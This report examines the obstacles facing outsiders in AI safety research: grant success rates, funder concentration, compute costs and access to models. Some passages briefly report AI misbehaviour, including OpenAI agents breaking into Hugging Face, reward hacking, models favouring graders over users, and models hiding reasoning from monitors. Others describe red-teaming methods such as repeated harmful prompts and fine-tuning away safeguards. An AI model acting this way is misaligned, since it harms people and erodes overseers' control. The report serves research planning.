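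A job at a well-funded nonprofit is usually more secure than a personal grant, because the organisation raises the money. Coefficient Giving, for example, has awarded Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63 million for 114 organisations in its main 2026 round, an average of about $550,000 per grant. SFF also promises to match outside donations to some of them, partly to make them less dependent on its own donors. But a nonprofit's funding can still change when its funders' plans do. On 7 February 2026, Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals on AI and forecasting. Less than three weeks later, it announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than it had promised.

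### Success rates

Few of these funders publish the number of people they turn down. The table shows what is available:

| Round | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | more than 800 | 60 | at most 7.5% | about £450,000 |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $30,303 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, first 2026 round | more than 100 | 8 | less than 8% | $16,500 |

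The Alignment Project's figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, and those in the other two rows come from Manifund. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 59% of them, so most applicants failed at the first stage. At grantmaking.ai, an experimental fund with $1 million to give, reviewers endorsed 91 projects, nearly three times as many as received money, so more money would have helped directly. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that accept correction.

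These rates are close to MATS's 5.7% offer rate in summer 2026. As with SPAR projects, applying to several funders improves the odds, but a weak proposal tends to be rejected by all of them, so persistence helps applicants with stronger proposals much more.

Grants from the LTFF may have been easier to get. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to write summaries, gives an acceptance rate of 19.3% for 2023 and a median grant of $25,000. It also lists the fund's total spending as $20 million, while EA Funds reports nearly $35 million, so its figures need checking against the fund's own records. If the acceptance rate is right, LTFF applicants in 2023 were more than twice as likely to be funded as applicants to these newer rounds.

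Manifund lists awards but not refusals for Coefficient Giving, SFF and BlueDot, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its lists. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, a faster award from one of about 40 people with their own budgets. That figure could mislead people because winning a Speculation Grant is the way to guarantee a place in the evaluation, so it describes applicants who had already passed the first test.

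Success rates also differ between groups. The Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, but the 60 projects it funded come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of the other 34 countries may have sent only one or two applications, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers favoured rich countries. The institute's three example winners are a nonprofit founded by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a team led by economists at Yale and MIT, and a pair at Stanford. The economists bring new methods to the field, but they work at elite universities. Anyone could use the published list to classify all 60 winners as insiders or outsiders, but comparing the two groups' success rates would also require the names of unsuccessful applicants' institutions.

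### Pay and the gaps between grants

The average doctoral student in computer science receives roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. A few other positions pay well. Schmidt Sciences is advertising up to three residential fellowships for 2027 at $160,000, with alignment and interpretability among the preferred subjects. MATS pays the equivalent of about $77,000 a year and Anthropic's fellowship about $200,000, but the standard term of each is less than a year.

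A personal grant usually pays less than a salaried job. A grant of $25,000, the Long-Term Future Fund's reported median, is equivalent to $50,000 a year before tax if it has to last six months. An employee on that salary would often also get equipment, insurance and paid holidays.

Suppose an independent researcher with this grant spends $3,000 a month. After six months she has $7,000 left, enough for a little over two months. To avoid a gap, she should apply for her next grant after about four months, when she has only four months of results. If she is rejected, the next funder may take another three months to decide, which is how long Coefficient Giving allows for its open calls. By then she needs savings, a partner with an income or another job.

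Former lab employees can often support themselves through such a gap, while a recent graduate with debts can't. Who stays independent therefore depends partly on who can afford to, and their success doesn't show that the route is open to everyone. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* acknowledges that applicants who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead. Funders could measure the problem by asking grantees how many weeks they worked without pay before the grant began, and by asking rejected applicants whether they had given up research.

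### Dependence on a few funders

The concentration index can also be applied to funders. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total in Manifund's list and expects to provide 54% in 2026. The index would then fall from 0.54 to 0.33, and the effective number of funders would rise from 1.8 to 3.0.

The improvement is uncertain because the 2026 figures are plans, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation has not yet published its list of AI grants. Without that money, the index for 2026 would be 0.42. Some funders also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money, and he is also paying $29 million of SFF's $63 million and about $5 million of the first Lightcone Commons round. Counting all of this as one source raises the index from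 0.33 to 0.35. Even on these less favourable assumptions, the funding is less concentrated than in 2025.

Relying on so few people can affect what researchers study. Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why colleagues in language research adopted mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Funders' preferences can also change quickly. SFF expected to give $2 million to $4 million through the Freedom Track of its 2026 round but recommended $31 million. It admitted that confusion in the same round delayed decisions and left some projects unfunded after its evaluators had recommended them. In October SFF withdrew a recommended grant from one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable. A researcher with one main funder has little protection when that funder changes its mind.

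People outside the funders' networks also have a harder time getting their proposals considered. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, doesn't respond to most proposals. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to give about the same, doesn't take unsolicited requests. Funders that search for projects themselves will tend to find people whose work they already know. The Transformative AI Fund's founders make a good case for open applications, arguing that some of their best grants will probably be for projects they wouldn't have thought to ask for.

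Defenders reply that these funders paid for the work when almost nobody else would. The LTFF started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety, and US federal agencies still have little interest in alignment research. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also says governments move more slowly than philanthropists. This is a strong defence of the early grants, because many independent researchers would have had no funding without them. But it doesn't justify closed selection now that the same funders have far more money and many more people want to apply.

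To see whether newcomers benefit from the growth, funders could calculate:

first-time share = money to recipients with no earlier grant from any AI safety funder ÷ all money granted

The published totals don't show what share of funding goes to first-time recipients. BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which specialise in individuals and new projects, expect to give $33 million in 2026, less than 2% of the total. The first-time share could be much higher, because new organisations sometimes get their first grant from a large funder. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, for instance, offers founders $200,000 or more. To measure the share, an analyst would have to match recipients' names across all the funders' grant lists. If the analyst checked only a new fund's own list, every recipient would look like a newcomer, including researchers who have lived on other grants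 for years.

### Money from the frontier labs

The labs and their foundations have become large funders too. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the labs. The money probably paid for projects by people who would not have got a job at OpenAI.

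OpenAI also says its grant does not influence how the institute selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But the first round's rules let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. This rule matters more for Anthropic, which backed the project from the start, than for OpenAI, which joined after applications had closed. There is no evidence that any company used the rule to block a critical project. Publishing the funders' scores, or leaving companies out of the scoring, would make that easier to check.

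Several AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with just over $10 million, and it chose one group of grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has far more money. It paid out about $7.6 million for all causes in 2024 and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Much of that will go to health and other causes. Safety researchers have no way to apply to the foundation, so for now its growth does little for outsiders its staff don't already know.

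Lab money also creates a conflict of interest when the recipients study the labs. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood relied on Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. But TNW expects much of the next wave of donations to come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that a fall in the value of AI companies would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just when it was most needed. Donors who own these shares may also be reluctant to fund research that could lower their value, even if nobody at a lab asks them not to.

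Some funders try to avoid these ties. Astralis takes no money from the major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving by default gives away its stakes in the AI companies it invests in, so that it won't profit from the policies it funds. Such rules have a price, since Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a very large new source of donations, and a nonprofit that refuses it may have to hire fewer people. Nonprofits that accept it could at least publish:

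lab-linked share = income from labs, their foundations, employees and shareholders ÷ all income

A group that tests a lab's AI models might get 10% of its income from that lab and 40% from people whose wealth is mostly shares in it. Reporting only the lab's grant would put the group's financial dependence on the lab at 10%, even though half its income is tied to the lab.

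## Compute

Researchers usually spend part of a grant on compute, the computing power that experiments use. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Researchers can buy GPUs, share their university's, rent them by the hour, or pay a company to run a model on its own machines. How much compute an outsider needs depends mainly on whether she studies an existing model or trains one herself.

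### What different kinds of research cost

Researchers don't need their own GPUs to test a closed model through its interface. They send prompts, and the developer charges by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Real prices vary a lot between models, so the examples here use invented prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. If a test asks 1,000 questions five times each, and every question and answer is 1,000 tokens long, it uses 5 million tokens in each direction and costs $90. Testing an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, costs more because the model rereads the record of its work at every step. If 100 tasks take 50 steps each, and the model reads 40,000 tokens and writes 500 at an average step, the test uses 200 million tokens sent and 2.5 million received, and costs $637.50.

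Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. A whole project with a small open-weight model can take a few days on one machine. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a total of 153 GPU-hours (hours of running one GPU) on A100s, a common Nvidia chip for data centres. Runpod, which rents out GPUs, charges $2.09 an hour for an A100 with more memory than the ones in the paper.

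Interpretability work often starts with activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text, stores the activations and trains small tools on them, for example to detect when the model is thinking about a particular subject. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so:

GPU-hours = 2 × parameters × tokens ÷ (operations per second × 3,600)

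An A100 can do about 310 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the formula gives 1.25 hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 100 million tokens. Real runs are slower. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) found that training with standard settings took about six times as long as such estimates, which would mean 7.5 hours here. If the model produces 4,096 two-byte numbers per token at each layer, the activations from one layer fill 819 gigabytes. Storage was $0.05 per gigabyte per month on an older Runpod price list.

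Training a model from scratch takes far more compute. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for several published models on the kinds of GPU that universities own, then multiplied to estimate the full training time. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, would take 18 days on four A100s, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Training all five Pythia models they tested, which range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, would take 129 days on eight A100s, or 24,768 GPU-hours.

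| Project | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer test | 5 × $3 + 5 × $15 | $90 |
| Agent test | 200 × $3 + 2.5 × $15 | $638 |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 153 × $2.09 | $320 |
| Activations from one layer, stored for a month | 7.5 × $2.09 + 819 × $0.05 | $57 |
| Training Pythia-1B | 1,728 × $2.09 | $3,612 |
| Training five Pythia models | 24,768 × $2.09 | $51,765 |

The first four projects cost little compared with the researcher's time. The fine-tuning project costs about as much as a day and a half of a MATS fellow's stipend. A commenter on *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off from being considered effective altruism* similarly says that the people on a project typically cost far more than $10,000 of compute.

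Published figures can leave out failed experiments, though. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, asked researchers how many GPUs they had used. Of 140 papers they could check, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. But even if failed runs tripled the cost of the fine-tuning project, the total would be only $960.

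Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers or actions, is also possible on a small scale. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models to be safer and compares its method with a reinforcement learning one, using only two H100s, the chip that followed the A100. If both chips ran nonstop for two weeks (a hypothetical length), renting them at $2.89 an hour each would cost $1,942.

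No outsider can afford to train a model at frontier scale. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training widely used models at more than tens of millions of dollars, and models have grown since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 1% of such a training run this year will pay for only 0.19% of one next year, unless compute gets cheaper.

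Renting GPUs has recently become more expensive. In about June 2025, Runpod charged $1.64 an hour for the A100 and $2.99 for the fastest H100. That H100 now costs $4.39 an hour, and the fine-tuning project that costs $320 today would have cost $251. Runpod's cheaper Community Cloud still rents H100s at the old prices. Large customers pay more too. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and GPUs for immediate rental had sold out. The shortage is a particular problem for outsiders, who often want a few GPUs for a few days and have no contract.

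Prices also differ between companies by more than they have risen. Spheron, which rents out GPUs itself, lists H100 prices from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour. Universities can often avoid these prices by buying their own machines. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Renting is still better for occasional use, but an independent researcher who needs the machine every day pays far more than a university does.

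### Who has the GPUs

The rise of deep learning was a good opportunity to study whether expensive equipment shuts people out, because almost nobody had expected GPUs to become as important as they did after a model trained on them won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used conferences outside AI, where deep learning had little effect, to estimate how many papers each group would have published at AI conferences without the breakthrough.

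Compared with that estimate, large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference. Universities in the top 50 of the QS World University Rankings published 40 more. Those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer.

This is strong evidence that less prestigious universities lost ground after 2012, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made experts and private datasets more valuable, and rich institutions had more of both. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the wording of papers and found that large firms wrote more about deep learning than universities did, which could be explained by compute, expertise or data.

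Besiroglu and colleagues tested the link to compute more directly, using about 1.2 million papers on 25 machine learning topics from 2012 to 2021. When words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became 10% more common in a topic's abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. Such words are a crude measure of compute, and the share also falls when academics stay in a topic but add co-authors from companies. The change is clearer in the training of large models, where academic labs made about 65% of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s.

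Surveys of individual researchers show how unevenly GPUs are distributed, although a few respondents can strongly affect the results. Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed 312 NLP researchers in July 2021 for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had access to, 87.8% (about 201 people) had access to 9.7% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs, an average of about five each. Fifteen people had access to 85.6% of the GPUs, and one of them had up to 3,000. Without that person, the share of the 201 would rise to about 13%. The answers were rough estimates, and colleagues who share a cluster may each have counted the same machines.

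Lee and colleagues found no general gap in compute between industry and academia, only a few people with exceptional resources. A survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise found that academics reported similar levels of hardware use to industry researchers, though they spent less on compute. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, and found that teams with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. These findings are compatible if most company researchers have about as much compute as academics and a few have far more, because those few raise the average.

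The main evidence on academics' access to compute in 2024 is a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues of 50 researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Some had to wait two or three days for access. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming GPUs. The sample is small, and it is probably better connected than academics in general because Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. The survey also doesn't cover independent researchers, who have no university cluster to use.

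Four GPUs are enough for a lot of publishable work. Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among the papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. Only research on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, used significantly more than other kinds.

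However, the computing power typical of published research is rising. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected 13,921 papers from the main language research conferences. Among those that reported their hardware in enough detail, the median capacity rose from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 median is roughly the capacity of four A100s (about 1,240 trillion), which was exceptional in 2020.

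Papers that use more compute get only slightly more citations. Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the total capacity but 27% to 32% of the citations. Among papers on the same topic from the same year, ten times the capacity was associated with a citation ranking only 3.5 percentiles higher. This is encouraging for outsiders, but Chen and colleagues could count only published papers, so their data leave out research that was never completed for lack of compute. In the 2021 survey, 57% of respondents had been unable to run experiments for that reason.

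Papers that only use a model through its interface are also missing, because they usually report no GPUs. A researcher who spends $5,000 on tokens may appear to have needed no compute. As more people work this way, GPU counts will become a worse measure of who can afford to do research.

### How much of this applies to safety research

These studies cover machine learning or language research as a whole, and nobody seems to have similarly surveyed safety researchers. The decline in academics' share of large models probably matters less for safety than for the rest of the field, because much safety research starts with a model somebody else trained. Red-teaming, for example, often requires only an interface and a budget for tokens. Agent foundations and policy research often need no GPUs.

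The evidence on ordinary university clusters applies more directly. Safety researchers who fine-tune models or study their activations need the same GPUs as other machine learning researchers and wait in the same queues. They may also need help using them. Besiroglu and colleagues note that large clusters require specialised engineers, whom academic groups often lack. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents couldn't run one job across several machines, so even researchers with access to enough GPUs may be unable to combine them.

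Some important safety questions take a lot of compute to study because they concern how the largest models are trained. Suppose a researcher develops a training method that stops a model with 7 billion parameters from reward hacking. A much larger model, trained for far longer, might reward hack in ways the small one couldn't. Someone has to train the larger model with her method to find out whether it prevents this. The same problem affects research on when deception first appears during training, and on whether removing dangerous material from the training data still works at full scale.

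An outsider can try to get around this by testing her method on models of several sizes and looking for a trend. If she has to train them herself, five models the size of the Pythia ones would cost about $52,000, twice the Long-Term Future Fund's reported median grant. Even then, she could learn little from the trend about an ability that appears only in larger models. For example, she can't test whether a safety method prevents deception by using a model too weak to plan it.

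Large open-weight models offer a partial solution, although they trail the best closed ones. A model that needs eight H100s costs about $35 an hour to run, or $843 a day, at Runpod's price for the fastest version of the chip. That is affordable for a short experiment. Researchers can test how a finished model behaves, but the finished model alone doesn't show which part of its training caused that behavior. Developers could help by also releasing copies saved during training.

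Safety researchers at frontier labs have to compete for compute too, because capability research and customer services use the same machines, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment, over four years. Such promises are hard for outsiders to check, because it is harder to tell whether a project is safety research than to measure how much compute a company uses. Researchers who want to run the largest experiments often need a job at a lab, but even that may not be enough.

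### Public computers, grants and credits

Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that governments give academics more compute and prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability and safety. In the United States, the main effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years. An older system, ACCESS, offers public computing in tiers. Small allocations are approved quickly and suit a first project, while researchers must compete for large ones. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions.

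Despite this broad reach, most of the use comes from large research universities. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top US category for research activity, made up about 71% of the users of these national resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. In a separate analysis, they count 146 R1 universities, equal to about 7% of the number of institutions that ACCESS has served.

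Each R1 user therefore used only about 1.2 times as much computing time as each user from elsewhere:

(75 ÷ 71) ÷ (25 ÷ 29) ≈ 1.2

The imbalance is mainly in who uses the machines at all. Some imbalance is expected, because R1 universities employ a large share of the country's researchers. Researchers elsewhere may also do less work that needs a supercomputer, not know that they can apply, or lack the time. Allen and Taufer stress the lack of time, because staff at smaller institutions often teach more and have less help with applications. Simpler applications would save them time but wouldn't help researchers who have never heard of the programme.

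Being at an R1 university doesn't make someone an insider in AI safety either. The category includes many state universities that most lists of elite universities would leave out. So the 71% doesn't measure the share of public compute that goes to insiders. To calculate that share, an analyst would need the names of the users' institutions and the compute time each one used.

The rules may soon change. The grant that pays for ACCESS ends in 2027, and in September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR permanently. The centre, which is still working out how NAIRR will operate, could help outsiders by reserving small allocations for first-time users, accepting people with no university affiliation and publishing how many applicants from each group it rejects.

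European programmes also tend to provide compute through institutions. Khandelwal and colleagues report that Swiss universities were due to share 10,000 H100s through a national initiative. In a day, that many GPUs could run more than 1,500 projects the size of the fine-tuning one, so access rules and staff time are likely to limit small projects there more than the number of GPUs does. Britain has set up an AI Research Resource, partly because academics lack compute. France's public computing organisation, GENCI, supported BigScience, an open science project on large models. A student at a little-known university can gain a lot from such schemes, but someone working alone probably needs a partner with an institutional account.

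An undated Alignment Forum post, *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?*, proposed that an organisation independent of any university run a shared cluster for academic alignment groups and independent researchers. The author wanted to measure demand first and knew of nobody willing to run the cluster. It could save money if its users kept it busy, but it would need engineers and somebody to decide whose experiments run first.

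For small projects, a grant is often simpler. BlueDot's average grant of about $7,200 would pay for 22 projects like the $320 one, although most grantees also have other expenses. A MATS place comes with a compute budget that covers these costs for a few months, but a researcher whose fellowship ends halfway through an experiment may need another grant to finish it.

Companies also offer researchers credits for using their models. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes checked in September 2026, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. It also lists Google Cloud credits offered through a Stanford institute and a computing programme run by the Connecticut AI Alliance, which are probably little use to people elsewhere. A hypothetical $1,000 credit would pay for 11 of the question-and-answer tests in the table but only one agent test.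 Credits for a company's own models can't pay for training an open-weight model on rented GPUs, and the company decides whose research to support.

### The cost of repeating leading papers

To see whether compute is becoming a smaller obstacle, an analyst could choose 20 leading safety papers and calculate each year what it would cost to repeat their main results. For each paper:

replication cost = lowest total of (GPU-hours × rental price + tokens × interface price + storage)

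The word "lowest" matters because people find cheaper methods. The original developers trained Pythia-1B on 64 GPUs for three days, or 4,608 GPU-hours. At Runpod's 2025 price of $1.64 per GPU-hour, that would have cost $7,557. With the more efficient settings that Khandelwal and colleagues found, the same training costs $3,612 today. GPU-hours fell by 62.5% while the hourly price rose by 27%, so the total cost fell by about half. Someone who looked only at rental prices would wrongly conclude that training the model had become more expensive.

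The median of the 20 costs is a better summary than the average. If 19 papers cost $500 each to repeat and one costs $5 million, the average is about $250,000, even though a researcher with $500 could repeat any one of the 19. Some papers depend on a private model, so nobody outside the lab could repeat them at any price. These should stay in the set as a separate count, because dropping them would make the field look more affordable whenever labs shared less.

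A fixed set of papers also becomes outdated. Repeating a paper from 2024 may get cheaper every year while new research gets more expensive, leaving outsiders able to reproduce old work but not to take part in current work. Measuring the cost of repeating a second set, made up of the leading papers from each new year, would show whether this is happening. The choice of papers also needs fixed rules, such as taking the five most cited papers from each of four kinds of safety research, because an analyst who chose freely could produce almost any trend.

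Published papers alone don't give enough information to calculate these costs. Only 16.5% of papers in the study by Hao and colleagues stated how many GPUs they had used. Chen and colleagues found that only 38% of 240 papers that named their GPUs gave any information about how much compute they had used. NeurIPS now asks authors to state the type of hardware, the time each experiment took, the total compute, and whether the project used more compute than the paper reports. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* is only one paper, but it gives enough of this information for anyone to price its experiments.

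Asking the authors would probably fill most of the gaps. When Hao and colleagues surveyed researchers about 312 papers, they received GPU-hours for 281 of them. For papers whose authors don't answer, the analyst could time a few steps instead of repeating the whole experiment, as Khandelwal and colleagues did. Their project tested nearly 3,000 configurations and used about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $4,200 at today's A100 price. A first estimate for 20 safety papers is therefore affordable now, and the analyst could work out the 2025 costs from old price lists. The result would be a minimum, because discovering something usually takes more failed experiments than repeating it, and a student also has living expenses while the experiments run.

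## Access to models

A researcher with enough money and computing power may still be unable to study the model she wants to. Companies own the most capable models and decide who can use them, how much of their internals outsiders can examine, and sometimes what outsiders can publish.

### Levels of access

Anyone with an account in a supported country can send prompts to a released model and read the answers. That is enough to find out whether the model will help with a dangerous request, but rare failures take a lot of attempts:

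chance of seeing a failure at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of a failure on each attempt and n is the number of attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. With 1,000-token prompts and answers, that costs $540 at the invented prices from the compute examples.

Token probabilities can let a researcher run the same test with far fewer prompts. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates the probability of every possible next token. If the harmful answers all begin with "Sure", the researcher can read the probability of that word after a single prompt. Open-weight models provide all these probabilities, while developers of closed models usually show only those of the few most likely tokens, or none.

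Fine-tuning lets a researcher measure how little extra training it takes to remove a model's safeguards. Some companies sell fine-tuning for some of their closed models but limit the training examples. With access to activations, she can look for signs that a model is lying when its answer looks honest. With the weights (the model's parameters), she can also disable one component and see whether the model stops refusing dangerous requests. Anyone with suitable hardware can do all of this with an open-weight model. For the strongest closed models, only the company's staff and an occasional partner can study the activations, and few outsiders get the weights.

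Training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can show when an unwanted behaviour began. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on this question. That work found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what their graders preferred over what users had asked for. The Pythia models come with their checkpoints and training data, so anyone can do similar research on them, but they are far weaker than frontier models.

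Access to unreleased models matters because labs use their newest systems internally before they sell them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of whether agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

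Researchers can have one of these kinds of access without another. A student can examine every activation of an open-weight model, while an evaluator might question a lab's secret model for weeks without seeing any of its activations.

### Partial insiders

People at METR are partial insiders, meaning that they have some of a lab employee's access but aren't employees. A lab's safety researchers can usually use its models, code and computers, see its plans, and have some chance of influencing its decisions. They are also bound by confidentiality agreements, often own shares in the company, and may not want to embarrass their colleagues. A lab could give an outsider access to its checkpoints without giving her shares, which would leave her freer than an employee to criticise it.

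Documents can be useful even without access to a model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this assessment, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

Researchers usually get this access through private negotiation. It helps to be an expert on a narrow subject, have friends at the lab, and belong to an organisation that can sign contracts and protect secrets. A newcomer with none of these might run an experiment on an open-weight model and, if the result is good, ask a lab to repeat it on a closed one. Someone at the lab would still have to be willing to consider the request.

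### What open-weight models changed

Before capable open-weight models existed, an outsider needed a lab's help to study the inside of a strong language model. Now she can download one, train it further and examine its activations without asking anybody. The developer can't suspend her account or edit her paper. She can also keep the exact model she tested, so other people can repeat her experiment after the developer replaces that model with a newer version.

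Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. A lag of this kind compares dates:

open-weight lag = date an open-weight model first reaches a score − date a closed model first reached it

The estimated four-month lag between closed and open-weight models is short enough for outsiders to study many recent abilities while they still matter. But the estimate is based on benchmarks, and an open-weight model that matches a closed one on those may be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. Open-weight models are further behind the labs' unreleased models.

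Research on open-weight models is best at showing that a behaviour is possible. If an open-weight model learns to hide its reasoning from a monitor, that proves this kind of system can do so, but it doesn't show how often a closed model does, because the closed model had different training data and rewards. Failing to find the behaviour in an open-weight model is even weaker evidence about closed models, since a more capable model might be better at hiding it.

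Methods transfer from open-weight models to a lab's own model more easily than measurements do. If a lie detector works on open-weight models of several sizes from three developers, a lab has good reason to try it on its own model, but the detector may not catch the same share of lies there. Researchers also can't use an open-weight model to test the filters and monitoring systems that a lab runs around its product, because those are separate from the model itself.

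Shared tools have reduced the work that safety projects take. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a free set of pre-trained tools for finding recognisable concepts in the activations of the company's open Gemma models. A student can start on her research question instead of spending weeks training the tools. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, a free library for running evaluations, lets researchers run the same test on many models without writing all the software themselves. These tools help most with models that outsiders can already access. Inspect can send questions to a closed model, for example, but it can't reveal the model's activations.

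### Accounts, identity checks and the law

Access to the most capable closed models has become more selective. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some customers to prove their identity with a government document before using certain models. Labs also restrict some of their most capable models, or those models' full hacking abilities, to selected users. When a model is very capable in hacking or biology, developers may make it refuse certain tasks for the general public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An outsider who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model is unable to do the task or was made to refuse it.

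An identity check is a small obstacle for most researchers, though it can exclude people whose country or documents the company doesn't accept. Selective release is a bigger obstacle because completing the paperwork doesn't guarantee access. The researcher access programmes mentioned earlier mainly help with the price of using models, so they don't solve this problem.

Researchers can lose their accounts for testing a model's safeguards. Testing a safeguard requires trying to get past it, which a company's terms of service may forbid. If a researcher sends 30,000 harmful prompts to find one rare failure, the company's automatic checks may flag her as a malicious user and suspend her account. She might also worry about being sued.

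*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies offer good-faith safety researchers a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical one, which protects their accounts from suspension. It argues that companies' researcher access programmes are no substitute, partly because the companies have their own interests. It also suggests that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. This vetting would help a student more than someone working alone, unless one of these bodies also accepted people with no institution.

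Support for a safe harbour for outside AI evaluators grew in 2024. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on an October workshop where many speakers agreed that these evaluators needed more legal and technical protection. Software security already has reporting systems, legal protections and rewards for people who find bugs. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, warned at the workshop that AI is harder to test than conventional software because its behaviour varies and the cause of a failure is difficult to identify. A safe harbour for AI would therefore have to allow many repeated attacks, which would make it easier for a real attacker to pose as a researcher.

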